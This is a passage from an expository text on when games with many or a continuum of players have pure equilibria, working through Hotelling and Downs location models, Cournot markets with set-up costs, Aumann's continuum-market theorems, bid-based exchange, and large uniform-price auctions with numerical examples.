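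Their application is electric car charging. An owner can charge at 3.7 or 7 kilowatts but at no rate in between, so the set of actions is not convex. The bill depends on everyone's peak and off-peak use, and all owners would rather charge fast. The researchers simulated populations of 2 to 32,768 owners with an algorithm that updates one owner's choice at a time. They measured the error as the amount an owner could still save by deviating, relative to the difference between the owner's best and worst options. With enough rounds of updating, the error levelled off at a value that was smaller for larger populations. With a fixed number of rounds, it fell at first as the population grew but could then rise again, because larger populations take longer to settle.

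## Which jumps remain when firms or candidates face a continuum of customers or voters?

In many economic models, a few large players, such as firms or candidates, compete for many small ones. A continuum of customers makes each customer negligible, but not each firm. For example, an owner who charges her car faster barely changes the load on the grid, but a power company that cuts its price may change thousands of owners' plans at once. A firm's profit jumps if a tiny change in its price makes a group of positive size switch together. The size of the jump depends on how many customers are indifferent at the same prices, and even in a continuum that can be all of them.

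### Two shops at the ends of a street

Suppose that shop 1 stands at the left end of a street of length 1 and shop 2 at the right end. They sell the same good, which costs nothing to produce, at prices p1 and p2. Each customer buys one unit and pays t per unit of distance to fetch it. A customer at x pays p1 + tx in total at shop 1 and p2 + t(1 − x) at shop 2. If a continuum of customers lives evenly along the street, shop 1's share of them is

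1/2 + (p2 − p1)/(2t),

or 0 or 1 when the formula gives a number outside that range.

Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929) introduced a more general version of this model. He was responding to Joseph Bertrand, who had argued in 1883 that either of two sellers could take all the other's business by charging slightly less. Hotelling thought this unrealistic because a customer may prefer the more expensive shop for many reasons, such as its service or because the owner belongs to the same church. In his model, transport cost represents all these reasons.

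With N separate customers, the share can only move in steps of at least 1/N, which rules out a pure equilibrium. If no customer is exactly indifferent, either shop can raise its price a little without losing anyone. If one is, at least one of the shops can win her for certain with a tiny price cut. But the gain from changing price is small. Suppose N is even, the customers are evenly spaced along the street, and both shops charge t. Each sells to half the street and earns t/2 per head of population. A shop's best response is to raise its price to just under t + t/N, which loses nobody and increases its profit by a fraction 1/N, or 0.1% with a thousand customers.

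With a continuum of customers, demand is continuous and shop 1's best response to p2 is (p2 + t)/2, as long as neither shop serves the whole street. Both shops charge t in equilibrium.

Shop 1's share falls from 1 to 0 as its price rises from t below its rival's to t above it, so the fall gets steeper as t shrinks. At t = 0 the model becomes Bertrand's, in which the cheaper shop sells to everyone and every customer is indifferent when the prices are equal. The table shows the largest jump in shop 1's share that a tiny change in price can cause.

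| Customers, all in different places | Transport cost above zero | No transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/10 | the whole market |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | the whole market |
| Continuum | none | the whole market |

At t = 0, both shops charging zero is still an equilibrium. But a shop has no best response to a positive price, because a slightly smaller undercut would always earn more.

### A block of customers who switch together

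Hotelling let the shops stand anywhere on the street. Suppose shop A is at 0.3, shop B is at 0.7, and the transport cost t is 1 per unit of distance. Customers between the shops still switch one by one as prices change. But every customer to the right of B has to walk past B to reach A, which adds 0.4 in transport costs, so they all become indifferent at the same price gap.

Hotelling's formula gives a price of 1 for both shops here, so each sells to half the street and earns 0.5. If A cuts its price to 0.61 while B stays at 1, A sells to 69.5% of customers and earns 0.424. At 0.59, A also wins the whole block of customers behind B, so it sells to everyone and earns 0.59. That is more than 0.5, so the formula's prices are not an equilibrium.

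In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) proved that no other prices are an equilibrium either. If the price gap is larger than the cost of travelling between the shops, the more expensive shop sells nothing and would do better to match its rival's delivered price. If the gap exactly equals that cost, at least one shop gains from a small change in price. The gap must therefore be smaller in any equilibrium, and Hotelling's formula gives the only candidate in that range. When the shops are at equal distances from the ends, the candidate is an equilibrium only if neither shop is closer to the centre than the quartiles, at 0.25 and 0.75. With shops at 0.2 and 0.8, a shop's profit still jumps when it undercuts its rival, but only to just under 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it earns at the candidate prices.

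Hotelling noticed that his formula could fail. In a footnote he considered a street of length 20 with shops A and B at 11 and 12, where the formula gives prices of 21 and 19. The price gap of 2 exceeds the distance of 1 between the shops, so nobody would buy from the more expensive one. He proposed prices of 19 and 18 instead. At those prices A sells 11 units and earns 209, while B sells 9 and earns 162. But if B cuts its price from 18 to 17.99, it takes all 11 of A's sales and earns nearly 360. Hotelling seems to have overlooked this kind of undercutting.

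The failure also undermines his best-known conclusion, that competing shops tend to move towards each other. As they approach, they reach positions with no equilibrium prices, so we can't say what they would earn there. *Model of spatial competition on discrete markets* (2022) finds the same sudden loss of all customers when the buyers are separate points on a chain. In its simulations, sellers who keep adjusting their prices can't settle at Hotelling's prices if those lie outside the region in which both sell.

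The block disappears if transport costs rise with the square of the distance. With shops at 0.3 and 0.7, a customer at x now pays 0.8x − 0.4 more in transport to reach A than to reach B. The difference is 0.16 for a customer next to B and 0.4 for one at the end of the street, so the customers behind B switch at different price gaps. D'Aspremont and colleagues showed that an equilibrium then exists wherever the shops stand. In this example both charge 0.4 and earn 0.2. Each shop would always gain by moving away from the other, which reverses Hotelling's conclusion. If they stand at the ends, both charge 1 and earn 0.5.

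They also warned that removing the jumps in demand is not always enough, because they found an example in which transport costs rise smoothly but no equilibrium prices exist. One possible reason is that a shop's best response can jump even when its demand does not. Suppose that half of the customers would pay between 9 and 10 more for shop 1's goods than for shop 2's, and the other half between 0 and 1 more, with tastes spread evenly within each range. Demand is then continuous in both prices. If shop 2 charges 8, shop 1 earns 8 per head by selling to everyone at 8, but 8.5 by selling only to the first half at 17. If shop 2 charges 10, shop 1 earns 10 per head by selling to everyone at 10, but only 9.5 by selling to the first half at 19. Shop 1's best price therefore drops from 18 to 9 as shop 2's price rises past 9.

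Such jumps would average out across many small players, but shop 1 is a single player, so its jump remains. Economists therefore restrict the distribution of customers' tastes. *Two is enough* (2023) cites a 1991 theorem by Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff, which guarantees a pure equilibrium in prices if the density of tastes satisfies a weak form of concavity and has no gaps. The theorem doesn't cover the example because there is a gap between its two groups of customers.

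### Choosing only where to stand

Some sellers, such as newspaper stands, can't choose their prices and compete only through location. Each customer walks to the nearest stand. If customers are spread evenly along a street from 0 to 1 and two stands are both at 0.4, each stand gets half of the customers. If one stand moves slightly to the right, it gets nearly 60%. This jump occurs even with a continuum of customers, because every customer is indifferent when the stands share a location. When both stands are in the middle, neither gains by moving, so that is the equilibrium.

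With four stands there is an equilibrium with two at 1/4 and two at 3/4. It depends on customers living exactly evenly, however. Fournier (2016), in *General distribution of consumers in pure Hotelling games*, considered a street where the density of customers rises from left to right, by as little as we like, and proved that no pure equilibrium exists for any number of stands from three up. The proof rules out the possible arrangements one at a time:

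- If three or more stands share a place, one of them gains by stepping to one side.
- A stand on its own between two others serves a stretch of fixed length, so it gains by moving right, where that stretch contains more customers. A stand on its own at the end of the row gains by moving towards its neighbour.
- The stands must therefore be in pairs, and each pair must have equally many customers on its left and its right, and as many as any other pair. But the stretch between two neighbouring pairs divides at its midpoint into two halves of equal length, and the right half has more customers.

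Having many stands still helps, because it makes the possible gains small. If the density of customers is smooth and bounded away from zero, then for any ε > 0 and enough stands, there are locations at which no stand can increase its number of customers by more than a fraction ε. Fournier's use of a fraction matters because, with thousands of stands, each has so few customers that almost any arrangement would pass a test based on absolute gains.

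With many sellers, customers concentrated at a few points can be easier to handle than a continuum. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, proved that a pure equilibrium exists if there are at least 2/p sellers, where p is the share of customers at the point with the fewest customers.

Suppose that 14 customers live in three towns along a road, with 2 in the first, 3 in the second and 9 in the third, and that each seller must choose a town. The smallest town's share of the customers, p, is 1/7, so 14 sellers are enough for an equilibrium. If 2, 3 and 9 sellers choose the three towns, each seller gets one customer. A seller who moved to the third town would get 9/10 of a customer, and any other move would give less. As the number of sellers grows, the share of sellers in each town approaches its share of customers, and the error shrinks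 roughly in inverse proportion to the number of sellers.

With seven sellers, these towns have no pure equilibrium. Every town must have a seller, and the first two can't have more than two each, because otherwise someone would gain by moving. That leaves four arrangements:

| Sellers in towns 1, 2 and 3 | A seller who gains by moving | Customers before | Customers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5 | from town 1 to town 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
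| 1, 2, 4 | from town 2 to town 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2, 1, 4 | from town 1 to town 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 3 | from town 1 to town 3 | 1 | 2.25 |

In the first row, the seller who leaves town 1 still gets half of that town's customers, because town 2 is now the nearest place with a seller. When every town has at least two sellers, a seller who leaves loses all its old customers to those who stay. The payoffs in the game with 14 sellers still jump just as much, but each jump is a loss for the seller who moves.

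### Smooth votes

Anthony Downs applied Hotelling's line to politics in 1957. Voters have positions between left and right and choose the nearer of two candidates, so both candidates take the position of the median voter. As with the newspaper stands, vote shares jump when the candidates take the same position anywhere other than the median, because every voter is then indifferent.

In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, Wolf and Meir (2026) remove this jump by letting people abstain. A person votes only if one candidate is closer than the other by more than her cost of voting. As the candidates approach each other, turnout and both vote shares fall continuously to zero. If voters' positions and costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each candidate wants as many votes as possible, the equilibrium positions are 1/4 and 3/4, and each candidate gets votes from 18.75%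 of the electorate.

The equilibrium assumes that candidates value votes for their own sake, as they might where public funding depends on them. If they cared only about winning, the left candidate could win by moving from 1/4 to 1/2. She would lose a quarter of her votes, falling to 14.1% of the electorate, but her rival would fall to 7.8%. With full turnout, the distinction between seeking votes and seeking to win disappears, because every vote one candidate gains is one the other loses.

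Continuous payoffs don't guarantee a pure equilibrium here either, because a candidate, like a shop, is a single player whose best response may jump. Wolf and Meir also study voters who are less willing to turn out when their own candidate is far from them. If most voters are near the two extremes and the candidates care mainly about their margin, there may be no pure equilibrium. They proved that none exists for one such electorate, using a computer-assisted calculation.

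The jump is harder to avoid when candidates can make a different promise to each group of voters. Suppose two parties compete by promising to redistribute income among three voters, who care only about their own money. Whatever party B promises, party A can take 2 more from one voter, give 1 more to each of the other two, and win by two votes to one. Then B can do the same to A, so there is no equilibrium. A continuum of voters doesn't help, because A can always take from 1% of them and give to the other 99%. When the two programmes are identical, everyone is indifferent, so a tiny change in one party's promises can determine how they all vote.

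In *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (1987), Lindbeck and Weibull restored equilibrium by assuming that voters also like or dislike the parties for reasons unrelated to income, and that the parties know only the probability distribution of these biases. Each person's vote still jumps, but the probability that she votes for A is now a continuous function of what A promises her. As in Harsanyi's version of matching pennies, the continuity comes from uncertainty about tastes, so it doesn't require a large electorate.

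They assume that each party maximises its expected lead in votes. In any equilibrium both parties make the same promises, which favour the groups with the most voters close to indifference. If a voter's satisfaction from consuming c is the logarithm of c, one more unit of money raises it by 1/c and raises the party's expected votes by f/c, where f is the density of voters who are indifferent when both parties promise the same. The parties equalise this gain in votes across groups, so consumption is proportional to f. Under the logistic distribution, a common model of such choices, f is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that a member of the group votes for A. A group that splits evenly then gets 2.4 times the consumption of one that favours either party by 88 to 12.

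An equilibrium exists if voters' biases vary enough. Lindbeck and Weibull's sufficient condition compares the rate at which the density of biases changes to the rate at which the value of extra money falls. The logarithmic example only just meets this condition. If biases were half as widely spread, the example would fail the condition, although an equilibrium might still exist.

### Why more voters make winning more abrupt

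A candidate who wants office cares about whether she has more than half the votes. Suppose that each of n voters supports her with probability p, independently of the others, and that n is odd and large. The number of votes for her is then approximately normal, with a standard deviation of √n/2 when p is near 1/2. Her chance of winning is about

Φ(2√n(p − 1/2)),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. At p = 1/2, its slope is 2√n × 1/√(2π) = √(2n/π), which is about 80 for 10,001 voters. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point in p therefore raises her chance of winning by about eight percentage points.

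*On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) uses Russo's lemma, which explains this slope. When p rises for all voters together, the slope of the winning probability equals the sum of the voters' probabilities of being decisive. With n voters, each of these probabilities falls like 1/√n, so their sum grows like √n, and a small shift in everyone's opinion has a larger effect in a larger electorate. In the limit of a continuum of independent voters, the winning probability jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 1/2.

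The same sharpening occurs under other voting rules, provided that even the most powerful voter's power shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows. If one person decides alone, the probability of a yes is p for any number of voters. Kalai and Lifshitz measure power by the Shapley value, which is a voter's probability of being decisive averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. Kalai had proved that the range of p over which the outcome is in doubt shrinks to zero exactly when the largest Shapley value does, and Kalai and Lifshitz show how fast it shrinks.

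Averaging over all levels of expected support p matters because one person can decide almost every outcome at some values of p and almost none at others. Suppose a million people vote and a judge decides whenever the margin is below 10,000 votes. In an even race, the margin is typically about 1,000, so the judge almost always decides. Once expected support passes 50.5%, the expected margin exceeds 10,000 and the judge's opinion soon stops mattering. The outcome is therefore in doubt only when expected support is within about half a percentage point of 50%.

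A sudden jump in the winning probability need not destroy an equilibrium. Suppose that neither of two parties can increase its expected lead by changing its promises. If the party with the larger expected lead is certain to win, and a tie gives each an even chance, then neither party can improve its chance of winning by changing its promises. But Lindbeck and Weibull show that with finitely many voters, if one party is more popular, its supporters are the voters most likely to be decisive, because leaving one of them out makes the rest of the electorate more evenly balanced. Parties that maximise their chance of winning therefore both favour these supporters more than parties that maximise their expected lead do.

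The jump matters more for parties that also care about policy. A party that prefers a position away from the centre might accept a slightly lower chance of winning to keep that position. It can't make that trade if the smallest step away from the centre cuts its chance of winning from one half to zero.

The jump gets sharper as the electorate grows because voters' choices are independent. If a scandal or a recession moves all voters in the same direction, a larger electorate doesn't average the effect away. Suppose that, after the candidates choose their positions, a common shock changes p by an amount drawn uniformly from −5 to 5 percentage points. In a very large electorate, the candidate wins if p plus the shock exceeds 1/2, so her chance of winning is 1/2 + 10(p − 1/2) when p is between 0.45 and 0.55. The slope in that range stays close to 10 as the electorate grows further.

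| Voters | Slope at an even race, independent votes | Chance of winning at p = 0.51, independent votes | Slope at an even race, common shock | Chance of winning at p = 0.51, common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 8 | 58% | 7 | 57% |
| 10,001 | 80 | 98% | 10 | 60% |
| 1,000,001 | 800 | almost 100% | 10 | 60% |

Models of political competition often include such a shock for this reason. In *Does Ideological Polarization Lead to Policy Polarization?* (2025), parties value both office and policy, and the probability of winning is a normal distribution function whose steepness depends on the variance of the shocks, not on the number of voters. *Divide and Diverge* (2024) assumes a uniform shock, which makes the probability of winning voters' support linear in the difference between what the two parties offer them. Payoffs are then continuous, so each party has a best response to any position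 of its rival. The model has exactly two pure equilibria, which are mirror images, and the parties take different positions in both.

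## How does a continuum of firms or traders justify price-taking?

An election may have a million voters but only two parties, and Hotelling's street has many customers but only two shops. In a market such as the one for wheat, the sellers are numerous too, and economists usually assume that each of them takes the price as given. Bonanno (1990), in *General Equilibrium Theory*, recalls Kenneth Arrow's 1959 objection that if every buyer and seller takes the price as given, nobody is left to change it when supply and demand differ. One way to answer Arrow is to start with firms that know they influence the price, and then make them smaller.

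Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard model of such firms in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and their total output determines the price they all receive. A Cournot equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

### A set-up cost and a sudden exit

Suppose the price is A − Y when total output is Y. A firm of scale α pays a set-up cost of αf if it produces anything, and it has no other costs. (A constant cost per unit would have the same effect as a lower A.) If the other firms produce Y′ in total, a firm that produces y earns y(A − Y′ − y) − αf. Its best positive output is (A − Y′)/2, which earns it the square of that amount minus αf.

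The firm therefore produces (A − Y′)/2 if this is at least √(αf), and nothing otherwise. As Y′ rises, the firm's best response falls smoothly to √(αf) and then jumps to zero.

In an equilibrium with n active firms, each produces A/(n + 1), which is also the price. These firms cover their set-up costs if the price is at least √(αf). The best output for a firm outside the market would equal half the price, so it stays out if that quantity is at most √(αf). The equilibrium price therefore lies between √(αf) and 2√(αf). The table gives the results for A = 1 and f = 0.04, assuming enough firms could enter.

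| Scale α | Size of the jump | Firms that produce | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 to 4 | 0.2 to 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 24 to 49 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 249 to 499 | 0.002 to 0.004 |

Each firm's best response jumps at every scale, but the jump shrinks relative to the market. The price approaches zero, which is the marginal cost and therefore the price under price-taking.

### Why a downward jump can be harmless

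Novshek (1984), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, explains why these markets have equilibria even though the best responses jump. His main condition is that a firm's marginal revenue, the extra revenue from one more unit, does not rise when the other firms produce more. If P(Z) is the price at total output Z, the condition is P′(Z) + yP″(Z) ≤ 0 for every firm output y up to Z. A straight or concave demand curve satisfies it. The cost function can take almost any form, as long as producing more never costs less and the function takes the lower value at any jump.

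Under this condition a firm never responds to higher output from the others by producing more, so its best response can only jump down. With two firms, we can apply firm 2's best response to firm 1's output, then apply firm 1's best response to the result. Both best responses are nonincreasing, so the combined map is nondecreasing and can only jump up. A function from an interval to itself can miss the diagonal only by jumping from above it to below it, so the combined map must meet the diagonal.

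The equilibrium need not be symmetric. Suppose that A is 1 and each of two firms must pay 0.16 to set up. If both entered, each would produce 1/3 and earn only 0.11 before the set-up cost, so both would lose money. If neither entered, either one would gain by entering. But there are two equilibria in which one firm produces 1/2 and the other stays out, because the other firm's best output, 1/4, would earn only 0.0625 before the set-up cost.

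For more than two firms, Novshek's proof finds an equilibrium by searching through possible values of total output. It starts with a total so high that the price and every firm's output are zero, then lowers the total. At each step, it assigns every firm an output that would be a best response if the firms together produced that total. These outputs grow and sometimes jump up, but the proof doesn't allow a jump that would take their sum past the total. If one firm runs out of suitable outputs before the sum meets the total, the proof raises the total again with that firm on a different path, and the sum and the total must then cross. The outputs form an equilibrium when their sum equals the total.

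An earlier theorem by M. McManus covers the opposite case. If all firms are identical and their marginal costs never fall as output rises, best responses can only jump up, and a symmetric equilibrium exists for any downward-sloping demand curve.

### Markets with no equilibrium

If demand violates Novshek's condition and the firms don't meet McManus's, an equilibrium may not exist. In one of Novshek's examples, each firm pays 10 to set up and 1 per unit. The price is about 99 until total output reaches a quarter of a unit, drops to 13.4 at 0.3 units, and then falls slowly.

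A firm on its own produces 0.25 and keeps the price at 99. A second firm can then profitably produce 3.125 units, which lowers the price to 7.25. The first firm can no longer cover its set-up cost, so it leaves. The second firm, now alone, does best to cut its output to 0.25, and the first firm wants to return. Novshek proves that this example has no equilibrium with two or more firms. He also gives an example with two firms that have no set-up costs and constant but different unit costs. More generally, if the condition fails at an output that could be optimal for some firm, there is always a set of firms for which the market has no equilibrium.

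Ordinary consumers can produce demand curves as odd as this one. Roberts and Sonnenschein (1977), in *On the Foundations of the Theory of Monopolistic Competition*, constructed economies with standard, convex preferences and technology in which firms with market power have no equilibrium. Bonanno explains that the usual assumptions don't prevent this because they don't ensure that a firm's profit has a single peak. That depends on how demand curves bend, and so on the third derivatives of consumers' utility functions, whereas convex preferences restrict only the first two.

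Bonanno illustrates the problem with two firms that have no costs and set prices for different products. As with the shop whose best price dropped from 18 to 9, each firm's best price jumps when its rival's price passes a critical level. The two best-response curves pass through each other's gaps and never meet. When everyone takes prices as given, assumptions about preferences, endowments and technology imply that an equilibrium exists. With market power, theorists usually have to assume directly that each firm's profit has a suitable shape.

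### What happens when the firms are small

Novshek (1983), in *Perfectly Competitive Markets as the Limits of Cournot Markets*, showed that this extra assumption becomes unnecessary when firms are small enough. For each scale α between 0 and 1 he considered a market with 1/α firms, rounded down, and at α = 0 a market with a continuum of firms. The firms may differ from one another, and their average costs may rise, fall or do both. He made two main assumptions:

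- The price is a twice continuously differentiable function of total output and of α, and it falls as output rises, reaching or approaching zero.
- The output that a firm obtains from a given expenditure varies smoothly with the expenditure relative to its scale, with α and with the firm's position in the population. In the simplest case, a firm of scale α makes y units at the same average cost at which its counterpart in the continuum makes y/α.

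He proves that for every small enough α the market has a Cournot equilibrium, and that as α goes to zero, total output in all such equilibria converges to the competitive output Y*, where price-taking supply crosses demand. Supply may cross demand without ever equaling it, because set-up costs can make supply jump from zero to infinity at a single price p*.

An equilibrium exists because small firms satisfy the marginal revenue condition. In P′(Z) + yP″(Z), the first term is negative and doesn't depend on the firm's output y, while the second shrinks with y. If the price is 1/(1 + Z)², for example, the condition holds for every firm that makes no more than a third of the total output. Novshek first limits firms to small outputs, so that his existence theorem applies, and then shows that no firm wants to exceed the limit. A firm with a large output would have marginal costs of at least about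 p*, and selling that much would push the price below p*.

The outputs converge because a small firm's incentives are close to a price-taker's. Suppose total output stayed above Y* by some fixed amount as α shrank. The price would then be below p*, and each firm's marginal revenue would be lower still, so no firm would produce more than a price-taker would at that price. But price-takers facing a price below p* produce less than Y* in total, which is a contradiction. Now suppose total output stayed below Y* by some fixed amount. The price would then be above p*, and a small firm's marginal revenue is almost equal to the price, so the firms would produce at least as much as price-takers would at some price above p*. That is more than the assumed total, which is again a contradiction.

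How fast the gap closes depends on costs. If average cost is U-shaped, the gap between total output and Y* is at most a constant times α. Suppose a firm pays α to set up and y²/α to produce y. Its average cost is lowest, at 2, when y = α. If the price were below 2, the firms that produce would lose money. If it were above 2√(1 + α) while some firms stayed out, one of them could enter at a profit. The price is therefore within α of its competitive level.

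With a set-up cost and a constant cost per unit, the gap can be as large as a constant times √α, as in the first example. Average cost keeps falling with output, so firms grow larger than their scale suggests. At α = 0.0001 there are 10,000 firms, but at most 499 produce. The price is up to 0.004 above its competitive level, compared with at most 0.0001 in the U-shaped case.

The jump caused by a set-up cost can even help an equilibrium to exist. Suppose an unlimited number of identical firms could enter a market with no set-up costs, and their marginal cost never falls. If producing is profitable for one firm, it is profitable for all of them, and total output would be infinite. But if no firm produces, one would want to start. Novshek points out that this market has no equilibrium unless even a monopolist would produce nothing. With set-up costs, a finite number of firms can produce while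 the rest stay out.

### A firm that never becomes small

Novshek's assumption of smooth convergence applies to each firm's costs as well as to the average. He illustrates this with a market in which the price is 3 − Y when total output is Y, and firms are labelled β between 0 and 1. In the continuum, firm β pays y + √(1 − β)·y² to produce y. At a price p above 1, price-takers supply p − 1 in total, so the competitive price is 2 and output is 1.

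In the finite market of scale α, firm β pays y + √(1 − β)·y²/α to produce y. For most firms the second term becomes steeper as α shrinks, which keeps their outputs small. But if 1/α is a whole number, the last firm has β = 1, so its cost is y whatever α is. It could supply the whole market at a price of 1 without a loss, however many other firms there are.

As α goes to zero through the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., total output converges to 4/3, a third more than the competitive output, and the price converges to 5/3. The last firm produces 2/3, half of the total. If 1/α is not a whole number, the last firm's β is slightly below 1. Its output in the limit then depends on how close to 1 its label is, and total output can converge to any number from 1 to 4/3, depending on the sequence of α.

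In the continuum this firm is a single point, so it doesn't affect total supply. In the finite markets, the proportion of firms with its technology goes to zero, but the firm's size relative to the market does not. Novshek notes that the problem would disappear if every firm had a maximum capacity proportional to its scale.

A firm can be negligible in the whole economy without being a price-taker. Parenti, Sidorov and colleagues compared firms that choose quantities, firms that choose prices and a continuum of firms that each ignore their effect on the market, all selling differentiated goods. In a large enough economy, all three lead to the same result. Depending on consumers' preferences, that result may be monopolistic competition, in which each firm still charges more than its marginal cost. For example, if a 1% price rise always reduces a baker's sales by 5%, he charges 25% above marginal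 cost even when he is one of a continuum of bakers.

A continuum of firms removes a complication that Bonanno calls the Ford effect, after Henry Ford's remark that higher wages would help his workers to buy his cars. A large firm's wages and profits become income that people partly spend on its products, so its decisions affect its own demand. *Toward a theory of monopolistic competition*, by Parenti, Ushchev and Thisse (2014), avoids this effect by assuming a continuum of firms, so that no single firm affects anyone's income.

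### Prices that nobody sets

Aumann's theorem justifies price-taking in a different way. It shows that the core of a continuum market coincides with its competitive allocations. The core is defined only by what groups of traders can achieve among themselves, and the proof derives the prices.

For any allocation in the core, consider the exchanges that would make each trader better off. Suppose that some weighted average of such exchanges, wanted by various traders, balanced out so that it required no goods from outside. Aumann shows that the exchanges can be chosen so that a set of traders of positive size wants each one. Groups of these traders, sized in proportion to the weights, could then trade with one another and all be better off, so the allocation would not be in the core.

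This means that no average of desirable exchanges can balance, so some plane through the point of no trade has all of them on one side. The slopes of this plane are the prices. At these prices, every exchange a trader would like costs more than she can afford, so she is already doing as well as a price-taker could. With finitely many traders, the argument fails because the weights in the average might require a fraction of a trader.

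A continuum also ensures that competitive prices exist. Suppose every trader owns one bottle of red wine and one of white, and cares only about how many bottles they have of whichever colour they have more of. If the prices differ, everyone wants only the cheaper colour. If the prices are equal, each trader wants either two reds or two whites. With 100 traders, half can take each, but with 101 traders the total demand for red is an even number and the supply is 101, so no prices balance the market. These preferences are not convex, because a trader is equally happy with two reds or two whites but worse off with one of each.

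Aumann (1966), in *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that a market with a continuum of traders has a competitive equilibrium even if preferences are not convex. By Lyapunov's theorem, total demand is convex even when individual demands are not. For example, if traders are indifferent between red and white wine but dislike mixing them, half can take red and half white.

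The argument depends on the number of commodities. In *What is Perfect Competition?*, Rustichini and Yannelis conclude that the interval [0, 1] is not a suitable set of traders when there are infinitely many commodities. They define perfect competition as an economy with "many more" agents than commodities, and prove that a competitive equilibrium then exists even if preferences are not convex.

### Prices made by bids

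Neither of Aumann's theorems describes how traders arrive at the prices, so they leave Arrow's question open. Shapley (1974), in *Noncooperative General Exchange*, gave an explicit rule in which the price of each good is the total money bid for it divided by its total supply. The traders' own actions then determine the price, without an auctioneer.

With finitely many traders, a buyer who bids more raises the price of every unit she gets. If her bid is a share s of all the money bid and the price is p, one more unit costs her p/(1 − s). A buyer with a tenth of the bids therefore pays about 11% more than the price for an additional unit. A seller who supplies a tenth of the good earns 10% less than the price from an extra unit. In a continuum, each trader's share is zero, so an extra unit costs a buyer p and earns a seller p, and both are correct to take the price as given.

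Dubey and Shapley (1977), in *Noncooperative Exchange With a Continuum of Traders*, turned this into a game with a continuum of traders and related its Nash equilibria to competitive equilibria. In one version, the money is IOUs, and traders face penalties if they can't redeem them at the end. In the other, the money is a commodity that is valuable in itself, and traders must pay in advance and can't borrow. If traders in the second version are short of cash, they may be unable to buy things that their later sales would pay for, so its equilibria can differ from the competitive ones.

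The rule also allows an equilibrium without trade. If nobody offers wine, a bid for it buys nothing, and if nobody bids for wine, an offer earns nothing. No trader can open the market alone, whether there are ten traders or a continuum. The continuum makes traders price-takers in open markets, but it doesn't explain why those markets are open.

Even in a market with infinitely many traders, some can keep their influence. If their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first has half the total. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2022) studied mixed markets, with some large traders and a continuum of small ones. They start from the result that an infinite sequence of large traders is neither necessary nor sufficient for a competitive outcome. They prove that if each large trader is split into ever more, ever smaller copies, the equilibria have limit points for every trader, and these together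 form a competitive allocation.

### Large auctions

In a uniform-price auction, the seller offers many identical units and all winners pay the same price, often the highest losing bid. A bidder who wants several units can gain by bidding for fewer. Suppose there are two units. Ann values her first at 10 and her second at 9, and Bob wants only one, which he values at 6. If Ann bids her true values, she wins both units at 6 each and gains 7. If she bids for only one, the price is 0 because no bid loses, and she gains 10, but Bob gets a unit that Ann values more than he does.

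Now suppose there are 1,000 units and 2,000 rival bids, spaced 0.005 apart from 0 to 10. If Ann drops her second bid, the price falls by only 0.005, so she gains from dropping it only if she values the second unit at less than 0.005 above the price. Swinkels (2001) proved in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions* that auctions of this kind come arbitrarily close to efficiency as they grow, even though their equilibria are generally inefficient at any finite size. In his model, bidders know their own values, but those values may follow different distributions, and total demand and supply may be uncertain.

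Having many bidders doesn't by itself make Ann a price-taker. If there are 1,000 units, exactly 1,001 bids of 10 and many bids of 2, the price is 10. If two of the bids of 10 are Ann's and she withdraws one, the price drops to 2. The same jump would occur with a million units and 1,000,001 bids of 10. The jump is unlikely to matter if nobody can predict demand that precisely.

*Efficiency and information aggregation in large uniform-price auctions* (Bodoh-Creed, 2013) gives continuity conditions under which the equilibrium strategies of a large auction converge to those of an exchange economy with a continuum of traders. Bidders may want several units, and one bidder's value may depend on what others know. In the limit, the price also reflects the information scattered among the bidders. An earlier version, *Approximation of Large Games with Applications to Uniform Price Auctions* (Bodoh-Creed,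 2012), includes bidders for whom units are worth more together than separately, but it proves approximate efficiency only when bidders know their own values or want a single unit.

A price can be uninformative even when each trader has a negligible influence on it. *Auctions, Actions, and the Failure of Information Aggregation* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2012) studies auctions in which each winner has to decide how to use the object before learning the state of the world. It finds equilibria in which the price contains no information about that state, even in very large auctions. For example, land might be best for vines if the climate warms and for pasture if it doesn't. Buyers who are confident of either outcome will bid high, so a high price doesn't reveal which one they expect.

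## Does every game with a continuum of players have a pure equilibrium?

Averaging over a continuum of players generally gives a pure equilibrium when payoffs depend on the others' actions only through a single number, such as the price in a large auction or the total output of an industry, or through a finite list of such numbers. When players choose from a whole interval of actions and care about the entire distribution of the others' actions, some games have no pure equilibrium, even though every payoff is continuous and no single player can affect that distribution.

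### A game without a pure equilibrium

Schmeidler's theorem on pure equilibria assumes finitely many actions. In 1995, Ali Khan and Yeneng Sun extended it to sets of actions that can be listed in a sequence, which excludes intervals. Khan, Rath and Sun gave counterexamples in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum* (1994, final version 1997) to show that the limits on the size of the action set can't be relaxed. The following game shows how such a counterexample can work.

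Each player t in [0, 1] chooses a number a between −1 and 1 and loses the difference between t and the absolute value of a. Player 0.3 therefore wants to choose either 0.3 or −0.3. Each player also receives a small bonus that depends on D, the distance between the distribution of actions and the uniform distribution on [−1, 1]. D is the largest difference, over all x in [−1, 1], between the share of players who choose x or less and the share (1 + x)/2 under the uniform distribution.

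The bonus alternates in sign over stripes of width D. It is positive for actions between 0 and D, negative for actions between D and 2D, and so on, with the signs reversed for negative actions. Within each stripe, its graph is a tent whose sides have slope 1/2. A player who moves away from t or −t loses 1 per unit and gains at most 1/2 per unit in bonus, so every player chooses t or −t. Players from 0 to D choose t, those from D to 2D choose −t, and so on. The bonus is never more than D/4, so it goes to zero with D and the payoffs are continuous.

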